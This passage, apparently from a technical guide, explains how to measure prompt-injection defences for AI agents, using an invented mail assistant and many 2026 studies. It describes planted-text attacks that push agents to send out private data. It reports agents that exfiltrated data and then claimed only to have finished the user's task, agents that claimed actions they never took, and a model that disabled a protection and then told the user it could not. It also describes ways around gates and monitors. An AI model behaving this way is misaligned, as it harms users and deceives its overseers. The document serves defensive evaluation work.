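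Only the last row is evidence that the gate works. A single run can include several of these outcomes. A planner might leave out the recipient, correct the mistake and then be blocked by the gate, so the records have to cover every attempt.

Failed delivery is easy to miss because the rest of the test looks normal. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark whose software planted the attacker's text only if a description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases, so 39 of the 43 texts never reached the agent. The benchmark still counted all 43 as attacks. Shaw's replacement does not start if the location does not exist, if the agent would never read it during the user's task, or if the attacker's goal depends on a tool the agent lacks.

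Even when the planted text reaches the planner, the planner can fail to act on it because it isn't capable enough. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a gate that checks each call against rules, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the planner. In AgentDojo's office workspace, no attack succeeded with or without Progent. In a typical run that the researchers examined, the agent read a calendar entry containing the planted text, answered the user's question and did nothing else.

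They also asked the planner directly to carry out the attacker's goals, and it could achieve three of the six. For those three, the zero suggests that the planner ignored the planted text. Attacks with the other three goals would probably have failed even if it had obeyed. Neither case tests Progent, and Narisetty and colleagues base their comparison on the bank and Slack simulations instead.

A model that fails to produce a usable tool call can appear to have resisted an attack. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* gave a small model planted instructions at six levels of attack. At two of these levels, only 58% and 50% of the model's outputs were readable as tool calls. The rest contained no refusal, and the researchers warn against treating the model's low rate of obedience at those levels as robustness. In a more extreme case, a coding model failed all ten trivial tasks in a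 test of basic tool use, and Shaw listed its security as "unmeasurable".

An attack can also fail because the agent lacks the tool it requires. In a small experiment from *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), attacks succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs in the basic configuration and in none when the agent saw only about 2.4 tools per task. The paper calls the zero result "largely structural", because the agent usually had no access to the tools the attacker needed. Removing tools is a legitimate control, but such a result doesn't show how the planner or a gate would behave if the tools were present.

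Ordinary tasks help to identify attacks that failed for reasons other than the control. If the assistant can't send a message its owner asks for, its failure to send the payslips is little evidence that the control held. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through conversation, pairs its attacks with matching harmless tasks for this reason.

*The Same Zero* (2026) compares two sets of defences, one relying on a gate and the other on a prompt that told the model to be careful. Both had an attack success rate of zero in 380 cases. With the prompt, the planner still proposed the malicious tool 23.3% of the time, but it mostly left the arguments empty, so the calls could do nothing. The agent with the gate completed all 20 ordinary tasks, while the agent with the prompt completed none.

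The gate combined two checks, which were also tested separately. One required the platform to have recorded an authorization for any high-risk tool, and it stopped every attack on its own. The other checked the call's arguments and let through 6.7% of attacks on its own. Testing only the combined gate would have shown zero successful attacks and hidden the weakness of the argument check.

### Why the transcript is not enough

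A transcript contains the planner's messages, its tool calls and their results. The final message is the least reliable part. In the one attack that succeeded in Shaw's tests of GPT-5.6 Terra without a defence, the agent sent the data out, then reported only that it had finished the user's task. Agents also report actions they never took. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) counts claims such as "money has been transferred" when the agent never called the tool.

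The tool calls are better evidence, but they cover only what passed through the agent's own program. They would not include the image request in EchoLeak, which came from the user's browser. If an adapter replaces an account number after the gate has approved a payment, the transcript still contains the approved number. A mail service can also time out after delivering a message, which leaves an error in the transcript.

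Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentCanary* that an agent can recognize an attack and still cause harm, or avoid harm without noticing the attack. A score based on the reply or on one tool call confuses these cases, so they record events in the surrounding system as well as the agent's own steps.

For the mail assistant, the developer can set up a test mail server that accepts messages to any address and keeps a copy. *AgentTriage* (2026) similarly routes outgoing messages to a receiver on the test machine. It also matches every record of a call with a record of its result, which reveals missing entries. These checks cannot detect events in parts of the system without logging, so the developer should also record network requests from the program that displays the summaries. If the assistant has memory, monitoring must continue into later sessions.

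Records from outside the agent are also insufficient by themselves, because an empty test server is consistent with all six rows of the table. AgentDojo's check of its simulated accounts is the right way to tell whether an attack had an effect, but *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) notes that a yes-or-no result does not show how close a failed attack came. The server's records show whether a message left, but to find out why one didn't, the developer has to trace the attack through the agent.

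### Following a code through four stages

Haochuan Kevin Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique code in each planted text and logged where it appeared. The log has four stages:

1. **Exposed:** the code is in the output of a tool.
2. **Persisted:** an agent writes the code to shared memory.
3. **Relayed:** a second agent reads the code from that memory.
4. **Executed:** the code is in the arguments of an outgoing call.

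The experiment included 950 runs with five models, 256 of them without an attack. In one scenario, an agent read a web page with planted text and saved a summary, and a second agent used the summary to send a report.

| Model | Attacked runs | Code saved to memory | Code in an outgoing call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
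| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Every model received the planted text. In the 40 runs with Claude, the first agent left the code out of its summary, so the second agent never saw it. Those runs therefore did not test Claude as the second agent, but a tester who counted only the final effects could conclude that it would be safe in that role. In a small follow-up, Wang had GPT-4o mini write the summary and Claude Haiku send the report, and the code reached an outgoing call in 2 of 3 runs. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that Haiku can let the code through in that position.

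DeepSeek's results depended on how the injected text reached it. When Wang placed the text in the agent's memory before the session, none of 24 attacks succeeded. When the text arrived in the output of a web or database tool, all 8 succeeded. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are roughly 0% to 14% and 68% to 100%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Wang suggests that the model gives less weight to stored records than to live tool output, but could not confirm this from its behaviour alone. Testing only one channel would have made DeepSeek look either completely safe or completely unsafe.

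This can also give a control undeserved credit. One defence that Wang tested scans text when an agent writes it to memory, so text already in memory never passes through the filter. If a developer had tested this filter with DeepSeek, using text preloaded into memory, probably no attacks would have succeeded, even though the filter would never have examined the text.

In tests with text planted in PDF files, GPT-5 mini did not open the file in any of its 18 runs, so the attack never began. Its attack success rate was 0%, which would have made it look as safe as Claude in a table of final outcomes alone. However, its rates of exposure to the text and completion of the user's tasks were also 0%. Wang excluded these runs from the analysis.

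A code tracks an attack imperfectly because it marks a piece of text, not the instruction's meaning. An agent could drop the code from its summary but keep the instruction, and someone reading the log would wrongly conclude that the attack had stopped there. If an agent quoted the code in an outgoing warning about the attack, the reader would wrongly conclude that the attack had continued. Wang checked 22 compromised runs by hand and found no errors of this second kind.

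### Sending forbidden calls straight to the gate

If a planner refuses every attack, following the planted text will show where each one stopped, but the gate will not have been tested. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, ran into this problem in April 2026 while testing a system that separates the model from the software that runs its tools, with a multi-layer gate between them to check each call. In preliminary tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused all the harmful requests with the gate, with only a safety prompt, and with no protection. Attack success was 0% in every configuration, so these runs could not show whether the gate worked.

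Fokou then used a test program instead of the models to send 280 harmful tool calls straight to the gate, as a completely compromised planner might. All 280 ran when the gate was off. In its default configuration, the gate blocked 277, or 98.9%. The three that passed would have deleted a temporary file, sent data to a plausible web address, and listed environment variables. A reviewer model inside the gate had misjudged all three.

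This is an assumed-compromise test. Every forbidden call reaches the gate, so the result does not depend on whether a model reads the planted text, follows it or carries it out correctly. The run with the gate off also rules out missing tools as the reason an attack failed. Alhindi tested a tool list in much the same way, using a script that made every call the attacker needed.

Testers still need to record which layer blocked each call. In Fokou's breakdown of 280 blocked attacks, fixed rules stopped 43, automatic classifiers 163, the reviewing model 73 and a simulated human 1. Someone who planned to use only the fixed rules would therefore learn little from the overall block rate.

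The 98.9% is also not the probability that an attack will fail in use, because it weights each of the 280 calls equally and Fokou chose how many of each kind to include. One of the 25 direct attacks got through (4%), compared with one of the 60 in the largest category (1.7%), so a different mixture would have produced a different overall rate. The figure doesn't measure how often a planner would propose any of these calls either.

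The test also covers only the calls its author thought of. In early tests, the rules missed password files and some system folders. Fokou added rules for them, along with 17 patterns for dangerous commands, before obtaining the published figures. This is a sensible way to improve a gate, but those figures partly measure how well Fokou corrected known mistakes. A fairer estimate would come from calls that someone else wrote and withheld until the rules were final. Fokou also acknowledges that the gate checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents.

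In its strictest configuration, Fokou's gate stopped all 280 attacks but also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The default configuration stopped 98.9% of attacks and blocked none of the legitimate actions, which is a more impressive result.

A report that a control held needs to be precise, as Leong (2026) shows in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. Leong tested a monitor that accepts only signed records and limits which files an agent can delete. In 1,350 trials, it rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records. None of the 83 attempts to delete a file outside the agent's permitted area succeeded, including 34 that used links a simple comparison of file paths would have allowed.

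Leong describes this as a test of whether fixed rules work as written, not an estimate of how they would withstand an attacker who adapts. The monitor also could not determine whether a permitted deletion was wanted. In 31 of 42 trials, a program with valid permission caused deletions inside the permitted area. A test limited to calls outside that area would have missed these deletions.

### Changing only the control

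Another approach keeps the model and tasks the same and changes only the control. Hossain and Mahmud (2026) did this in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* with what they call a containment floor, a check that stops an agent from changing certain of its own settings, including those that determine where it can write files, who can message it and which commands it may not run. The study used ordinary requests, with no planted text. In one, a user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same Wi-Fi, and the model's easiest solution was to open the agent to the whole local network.

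Before involving any model, the researchers wrote each protected setting to a spare copy of the settings file without the floor, then read it back. All six changes worked, so a broken tool could not explain a later count of zero saved changes. In each test, they counted an attempt if the model's call would change a protected setting, and a saved change if the new value was in the file at the end. They did not rely on the model's reply. In one case, the model switched off a protection and then told the user that it could not.

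These are the results for their main model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Protection | Requests | Attempted a forbidden change | Saved a forbidden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 25 | 25 |
| Prompt that named the forbidden settings | 72 | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt that described the forbidden effects | 72 | 19 | 19 |
| Floor | 72 | 26 | 0 |

With the floor, the model attempted changes about as often as with no protection, but none took effect. The tool descriptions were identical in both conditions, so the floor is the only good explanation for the difference. The prompts made the model try less often, but every attempt succeeded.

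Prompts also gave uneven protection. The prompt that named the settings stopped all 36 requests that used those names, but 10 of the 36 requests that only described a goal still led to a forbidden change. The prompt that described the effects stopped every request that described a goal, but only 17 of the 36 that named a setting. A developer who tested either prompt only with requests worded the same way would have seen no failures.

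Across two models and two versions of the tool descriptions, the floor faced attempts in 65 of 167 cases and allowed none. Hossain and Mahmud write, "The zero follows from the code; the 65 is the measurement." They contrast this with an earlier test that used six hostile web pages against another gate in the same system. No harmful action occurred in any of three runs, but the model never attempted one, so the gate was not tested.

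The floor's guarantee applies only to changes made through one settings tool, so an agent with a command shell could bypass it by editing the file directly. The sample of 72 requests also contains only 12 different requests, each repeated six times.

Yuhang Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, changed even less between conditions. In both, the same model reviewed the agent's plan and could flag a dangerous step. The program logged the flag and continued in one condition, and stopped the run in the other. Any difference should therefore come from how the program responded to the flag. Attack success fell from 48.3% of 203 runs with logging only to 10.8% of 194 runs when a flag stopped the run.

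The paper describes the result with two probabilities. The reviewer detects an attack with probability p_d, and the program then stops with probability p_e. The chance that an attack succeeds should be at least

1 − p_d × p_e

If the program ignores every flag, p_e is 0, and a better reviewer makes no difference. This distinction is useful, but the formula predicts much higher attack success rates than those measured. With p_d at about 0.71, it predicts 100% when the program only logs flags and at least 29% when it acts on them.

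The formula assumes that an attack always succeeds unless the reviewer stops it. In the experiment, more than half of the attacks failed even when the program ignored the flags. Multiplying the 48.3% that succeeded by the 29% the reviewer should miss gives 14%, which is much closer to the measured 10.8%. This calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch attacks that would have succeeded and attacks that would have failed anyway.

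The study is weaker evidence about prompt injection. Most of its attacks inserted a harmful step directly into the agent's plan, which an outsider who can only send an email cannot do. When the harmful text came through a tool's output, attacks succeeded in 1.8% of runs with logging and 0.9% with blocking. With about 110 runs in each condition, those rates amount to two successes and one. Two models judged success from the final plan, so the experiment did not check for effects in an outside system, and Yuhang Wang counted every stopped run as a failed attack.

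Switching a control on can also change what the agent does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran the same 949 AgentDojo cases with and without a gate. In five cases, the attack succeeded only with the gate on, because blocking one call led the agent into a different attack. Far more attacks succeeded only with the gate off, so the gate still helped overall. But a developer should compare the totals rather than assume that every case would otherwise have continued in the same way. No attack succeeded without the gate in the 560 office workspace cases, so those cases could not show any benefit from it.

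### Four cells for the mail assistant

The developer of the mail assistant can combine these methods in one test. The numbers in this example are invented. All runs use invented payslips and the test mail server. In half of them, the real planner reads the attacker's email and responds as it normally would. In the other half, a script always proposes a forbidden message, with 200 variations in the recipient and content. The developer tests both the planner and the script with the gate off and with it on, using 200 runs for each of the four combinations, then counts the runs in which payslips reached a forbidden address on the server.

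| What proposes the calls | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Real planner | 4 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Script | 200 of 200 | 6 of 200 |

With the real planner, the fall from four effects to none looks encouraging, but chance could easily produce it. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the gate made no difference. Given four effects among 400 runs, the probability that all four fall on the same side is

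p = 2 × (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.12

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided by including the case where all four effects occur with the gate on. A result of 0.12 means that about one test in eight would look this uneven by chance. There were too few effects to tell whether the gate works, so this result is not evidence that it is useless. Even with a gate that missed half of the forbidden calls, 200 runs would produce no effects about 13% of the time.

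To get a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, the developer would need at least six effects with the gate off and none with it on. If 2% of runs with the gate off produced an effect and the gate let nothing through, the developer would need about 400 runs in each cell for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. Shaw had the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Terra. One of 43 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with a control that limited the available tools, but the difference was not statistically significant.

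The gate's log can be more informative than the p-value. If it contains five denials of forbidden messages from the real planner, and the test server received none of those messages, the gate stopped five attempts. If it contains no denials, those 200 runs never tested the gate, so the zero result is not evidence that the gate works.

The script provides much clearer evidence about the gate. The number of effects fell from 200 to 6, which chance cannot plausibly explain, and the planner played no part in the drop. The gate stopped 97% of these calls. The script also exposed six calls that the gate wrongly allows, which nothing in the real planner's runs had indicated. After correcting the rules, the developer would need new forbidden calls to test them, for the same reason that Fokou's figures may be too favourable.

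The two rows are consistent. If the real planner causes the effect in 2% of runs without a gate, and the gate lets through 3% of forbidden calls, the expected rate with the gate on is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%, or about one run in 1,700. A test of 200 runs would usually find none. This estimate holds only if the planner's forbidden calls resemble the script's, which they won't if an attacker has found one of the six gaps and steers the planner towards it.

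The developer needs the runs with the gate off to interpret either row. Without them, the real planner's zero could mean that the attacker's email never arrived, and the script's 194 failures could be due to an expired password on the test mail account. Suppose only 150 of the script's calls had worked with the gate off. The other 50 would have failed anyway, so the gate's failure rate would be 6 out of 150 (4%), not 6 out of 200. The gate's log should also contain 194 denials. If it contains only 180, something else stopped the other 14 calls.

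With the gate on, the developer also has to run ordinary requests, such as sending a flight number to a partner, and check that those messages reach the test server with the right content.

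## What a count of successful attacks shows

The developer of the mail assistant counted an attack as successful if payslips reached a forbidden address. Another tester could score the same runs differently and report a much higher or lower rate. Readers can also learn little from a count about attacks outside the test, the legitimate work a control blocks, or how serious each success was.

### First steps, complete actions and exact arguments

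*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence of the same name that analyses an agent's steps as if they were a computer program. The paper sorts attacks into four outcomes to describe partial successes. The table applies these labels to 100 invented attacks on the mail assistant.

| What the assistant did | AgentArmor label | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only summarized the mail | Attack failure | 60 |
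| Searched for the payslips but sent nothing | Half attack with half action | 20 |
| Sent the payslips to a misspelled version of the attacker's address | Half attack with false parameter | 12 |
| Sent the payslips to the attacker | Full attack | 8 |

A tester who counts any step towards the attacker's goal as a success would report a 40% success rate. The rate falls to 20% if the agent must complete the action, whatever the arguments, and to 8% if the address must also be right.

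The owner would count every message that the mail service delivered, and none of these rates quite does that. The attacker gained nothing from the 12 messages sent to a misspelled address, but if that address belongs to somebody, a stranger now has the payslips, which the owner's rule also forbids.

AgentDojo's check is stricter. Wang, Liu and colleagues write that it records a failed attack if the attacker wants all the unread mail and the agent forwards all but one message. Their own labels capture such cases, but a language model assigns the labels from the prompts and the agent's list of actions, without checking what changed outside the agent. They report that AgentArmor reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 41% to 3%. They define success as inducing "unintended actions", which could include partly completed attacks, so the 3% is hard to compare with rates from AgentDojo's own check.

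A model judge can greatly overcount successful attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if software finds the attacker's change in the simulated environment. The paper compares these results with the verdicts of a model that scored the agent's first response. The judge caught every real success, but only 52.3% of its "success" verdicts were right when the planner was the small model Qwen3-4B, and 29.4% when it was GPT-5.

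Combined with the judge's overall accuracy (53.1% and 85.9%), these figures imply that measuring success with this judge would have given rates of about 98% and 20%, when the true rates in that comparison were about 51% and 6%. Hofer and colleagues used the judge to guide their search for attacks, not to measure success, and a judge that saw the whole run would probably be more accurate.

The success rate also depends on what is counted. Two of the attack methods tested against GPT-5 succeeded in 4.5% and 4.7% of runs. They succeeded at least once in four attempts for about 14% and 30% of the combinations of user task and attacker's goal. The second method therefore worked on about twice as many combinations, even though the two methods had nearly the same success rate per run.

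*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into security tests, counts an attack as successful once the agent requests the malicious call with the required arguments, even if the call never runs. This is a good measure of the planner, but if the tester records requests before they reach a gate, even a perfect gate would appear to do nothing.

The count also depends on the definition of an attack. A job applicant may describe their qualifications in a résumé but may not tell the agent to hire them, so only the instruction to hire them counts as an attack. A benchmark that also included ordinary false claims would divide by a different total, and its success rate would partly measure how well agents detect lies.

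### Agents that start but do not finish

The benchmark *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests web agents on working copies of a code-hosting site and a discussion forum. A model judges whether planted text diverted the agent from the user's task, and separate software checks whether the attacker's goal was complete at the end. Far more attacks diverted the agent than achieved the attacker's goal. Each row below covers 84 cases.

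| Planner | Diverted from the user's task | Completed the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, using browser tools | 53.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, reading pages as text | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, using screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1, using browser tools | 85.7% | 16.7% |

Planted text diverted GPT-4o mini more often than it diverted GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o mini looks safest by the second measure. Many diverted agents got lost or made mistakes before finishing the attacker's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". The protection is temporary, since a model that is better at the user's tasks will usually be better at the attacker's too.

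A low completion rate also makes it hard to measure how well a defence works. In tests of *Prismata* (2026), a defence for web agents, one type of WASP attack succeeded once without the defence and never with it, but a difference of one run is almost no evidence that the defence stops that type of attack.

Kolluri and colleagues counted every diversion when they tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, and reported none. This is a stronger result than no completed attacks, which could also happen if agents obeyed the attacker but failed to finish.

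### Calls referred to a person

Some gates can refer a call to a person instead of running or blocking it. Yang scored the 560 actions that a gate should block in two ways, first counting a referral as a catch and then as a miss. The choice mattered most for the GPT-5.5 judge, which referred 47 of the actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they counted as misses.

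Yang reports that the choice reversed five conclusions, each time making GPT-5.5 look better when referrals counted as catches:

- It went from being the most accurate judge to an ordinary one.
- Its errors had seemed less correlated with those of the other judges, but this difference disappeared.
- Adding it to the other three judges had seemed to catch 21 more actions, but 8 of these were referrals.
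- The apparent benefit of combining judges from different companies fell by about half.
- Pairs that combined fixed rules with a judge beat pairs of judges in 6 of 12 comparisons on one set of actions under the first rule, and in all 12 under the second.

"Reversed" is too strong for some of these, because the benefit only got smaller. But a buyer could easily have chosen a different judge under the other rule.

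The right score depends on what the person does next. If a reviewer stops a share h of the referred actions, the judge's effective miss rate is

(8 + 47 × (1 − h)) / 560

because GPT-5.5 allowed 8 actions outright. Yang's two rules correspond to h = 1 and h = 0. If reviewers stopped 60%, roughly the share of excessive actions that people stopped in Yan's study, the result would be 4.8%. At the 13.6% from Anthropic's study, it would be 8.7%. Those studies used different tasks, so the calculation only illustrates how much depends on the reviewer.

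### When no attack succeeds

The formula for repeated attempts also shows how high the true rate could be when a test finds no successes. If the true rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996.

| Independent runs, no successes | Upper bound on the true rate |
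|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the true success rate were 1%, a test of 300 runs would still find no successes about 5% of the time. Finding none therefore doesn't rule out a 1% rate, though it doesn't mean the rate is probably close to 1% either. At a 1% rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* follows this practice and reports 0 successes in 156 as a range of 0% to 2%. Yang found no action among 129 that both the rules and a judge had missed, and likewise reported only a bound.

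### Ten attacks repeated thirty times

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a tester runs each of ten attack texts 30 times and sees no successes in 300 runs. If each text either always works or never works against this planner, the repeats add no information, so the test has only ten observations. The bound then rises from about 1% to about 26%.

Most planners are somewhere in between, because they can respond differently to the same text. A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent runs the test is worth:

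effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per text, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different texts) to 1 (identical). With 300 runs and m = 30, a ρ of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of about 77 and a bound of 3.8%, while a ρ of 0.5 gives about 19 and 14%. A tester who has seen no successes cannot estimate ρ from the results, so the tester's report has to give the number of different texts as well as the number of runs.

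*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports that 7.7% of attacks got past the task permissions, all in the same task. Treating the 156 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 4% to 13%. An analysis that also allowed for the choice of tasks widens it to 0% to 23%.

Repeating one attack is still useful for learning how reliably it works. But 300 different attacks cover far more of what the planner might encounter, as long as they aren't just light rewordings of one message, which would cover little more than the repeats do.

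### What a larger sample cannot show

Even a test with 300 different attacks can bound the success rate only for attacks like those in the sample. An attacker who adapts searches for texts that work instead of choosing at random from the tester's collection. Nasr and colleagues broke defences this way, even though the reported attack success rates were near zero.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a model without an added defence. Seven fixed attack templates succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo. When automated attackers and human experts could adapt their attacks, the worst-case rate was 97.6%. The second figure comes from a narrower set of tasks and combines the best results of several attackers, so the difference is not due to adaptation alone. Even so, nobody could have predicted the second figure by repeating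 the first test.

The fixed templates also understated the benefit of the researchers' own defence, which turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. The defence lowered the attack success rate only from 1.5% to 0.8% on the templates, but from 97.6% to 9.5% in the adaptive test.

A gate made only of fixed rules needs a different kind of test. It always returns the same answer for the same call and surrounding facts, so running one forbidden call 10,000 times provides no more information than running it once. The developer needs to know which kinds of call the rules cover and which routes to the outside world pass through the gate.

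A larger sample can make a misleading miss rate more precise. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of 473 actions from two collections that developers had used to tune or correct it, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 9%. It missed 52.9% of a third collection, which its rules did not cover. Testing more actions from the first two collections would have narrowed the interval without revealing the higher miss rate on the third.

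A small set of well-chosen calls can reveal more than a larger set of fixed attacks. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, 33 variants clearly separated the simple argument checks from the hardened ones, after 156 fixed attacks on each of two models had failed to do so.

For the mail assistant, the developer should list every field that can hold a recipient and every feature that can send data out, including images in displayed summaries. The developer should then test each rule on each route with at least one forbidden call. If the gate also uses a model as a reviewer, the developer needs a large sample too, because the model's answers can vary.

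### Blocked work

A gate that denies every call has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the legitimate work that the agent still completes. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared AgentArmor with two other defences on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |
| Progent | 2% | 64% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% |

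In a comparison by AgentArmor's developers, AgentArmor let more attacks succeed than the other two defences, but agents using it completed by far the most tasks. Many owners would accept the extra successful attacks in exchange if their agent can't do much damage.

Measuring task completion only when nobody is attacking is not enough either. AgentArmor stops the whole run when it detects an attack, whereas some other defences block one tool call and let the agent continue. A GPT-4o agent protected by AgentArmor completed 72% of tasks without an attack and 48% across nine kinds of attack. An attacker who cannot steal anything from such an agent may still be able to stop it from working.

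A defense that prevents attacks from succeeding can also make an agent much less useful. In tests by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, no attack succeeded against CaMeL on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, but it scored only 33.7% for task completion, compared with 82.5% for an undefended agent. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, its task completion score was zero. The researchers also had trouble delivering some attacks to CaMeL, so the lack of successful attacks is not entirely due to its security.

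The unit of counting also matters for wrongly blocked calls. A gate that blocks only 1% of legitimate calls will interrupt about 18% of tasks that need 20 calls (1 − 0.99^20), if the errors are independent. Owners will notice the interruptions and may switch the gate off.

### Severity

An attack success rate gives a false status report the same weight as a stolen mailbox. The 10-point harm scale in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* separates the two. Writing a file scores 3, deleting one scores 7, and sending out confidential data scores 10. Each run receives the score of its worst effect. With a simulated planner that always obeyed the attacker, three of the gates compared as follows:

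| Gate | Runs with any forbidden effect | Runs with a severe effect (8 or more) | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Hardened argument checks | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Task permissions | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |

Moving from the tool list to hardened argument checks reduced successful attacks by a third, but it prevented nearly nine in ten of the severe ones. The success rate alone would greatly understate the improvement.

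Averages can also hide severity. Suppose one version of the mail assistant leaks the payslips in 1 of 100 attacks, while another saves an unwanted draft in 10 of 100. Counting a draft as a file, the first averages 0.1 on this scale and the second 0.3. Most owners would still prefer the second, because they can delete a draft but can't recall the payslips. A report should list what each successful attack did, so that readers can apply their own weights.

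The weight of an attack also depends on whom it harms. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, criticizes earlier tests for not accounting for how harm is distributed, since one attack can affect people very differently. For example, a phishing link sent from the owner's account may harm a friend more than the owner.

### What a report should state

A reader can interpret an attack success rate if the report also states:

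1. What counted as a success, what evidence established it, and how the testers scored calls referred to a person.
2. The number of different attacks and tasks, how often the testers repeated each one, and the number of successes, with a bound or interval.
3. How many attacks reached the planner, how many forbidden calls reached the control, and what happened with the control off.
4. What the attacker knew, whether the attacker could adapt, and how many attempts the test allowed.
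5. Which rules and routes the testers checked, and which they left out.
6. How many legitimate tasks the agent completed with and without the control, both under attack and in ordinary use, and how many calls the control wrongly blocked.
7. Every kind of harmful effect that got through, with its severity and who would bear the harm.
8. The versions and settings of the planner and the control. In Yang's study, a different version of one judge from the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches.
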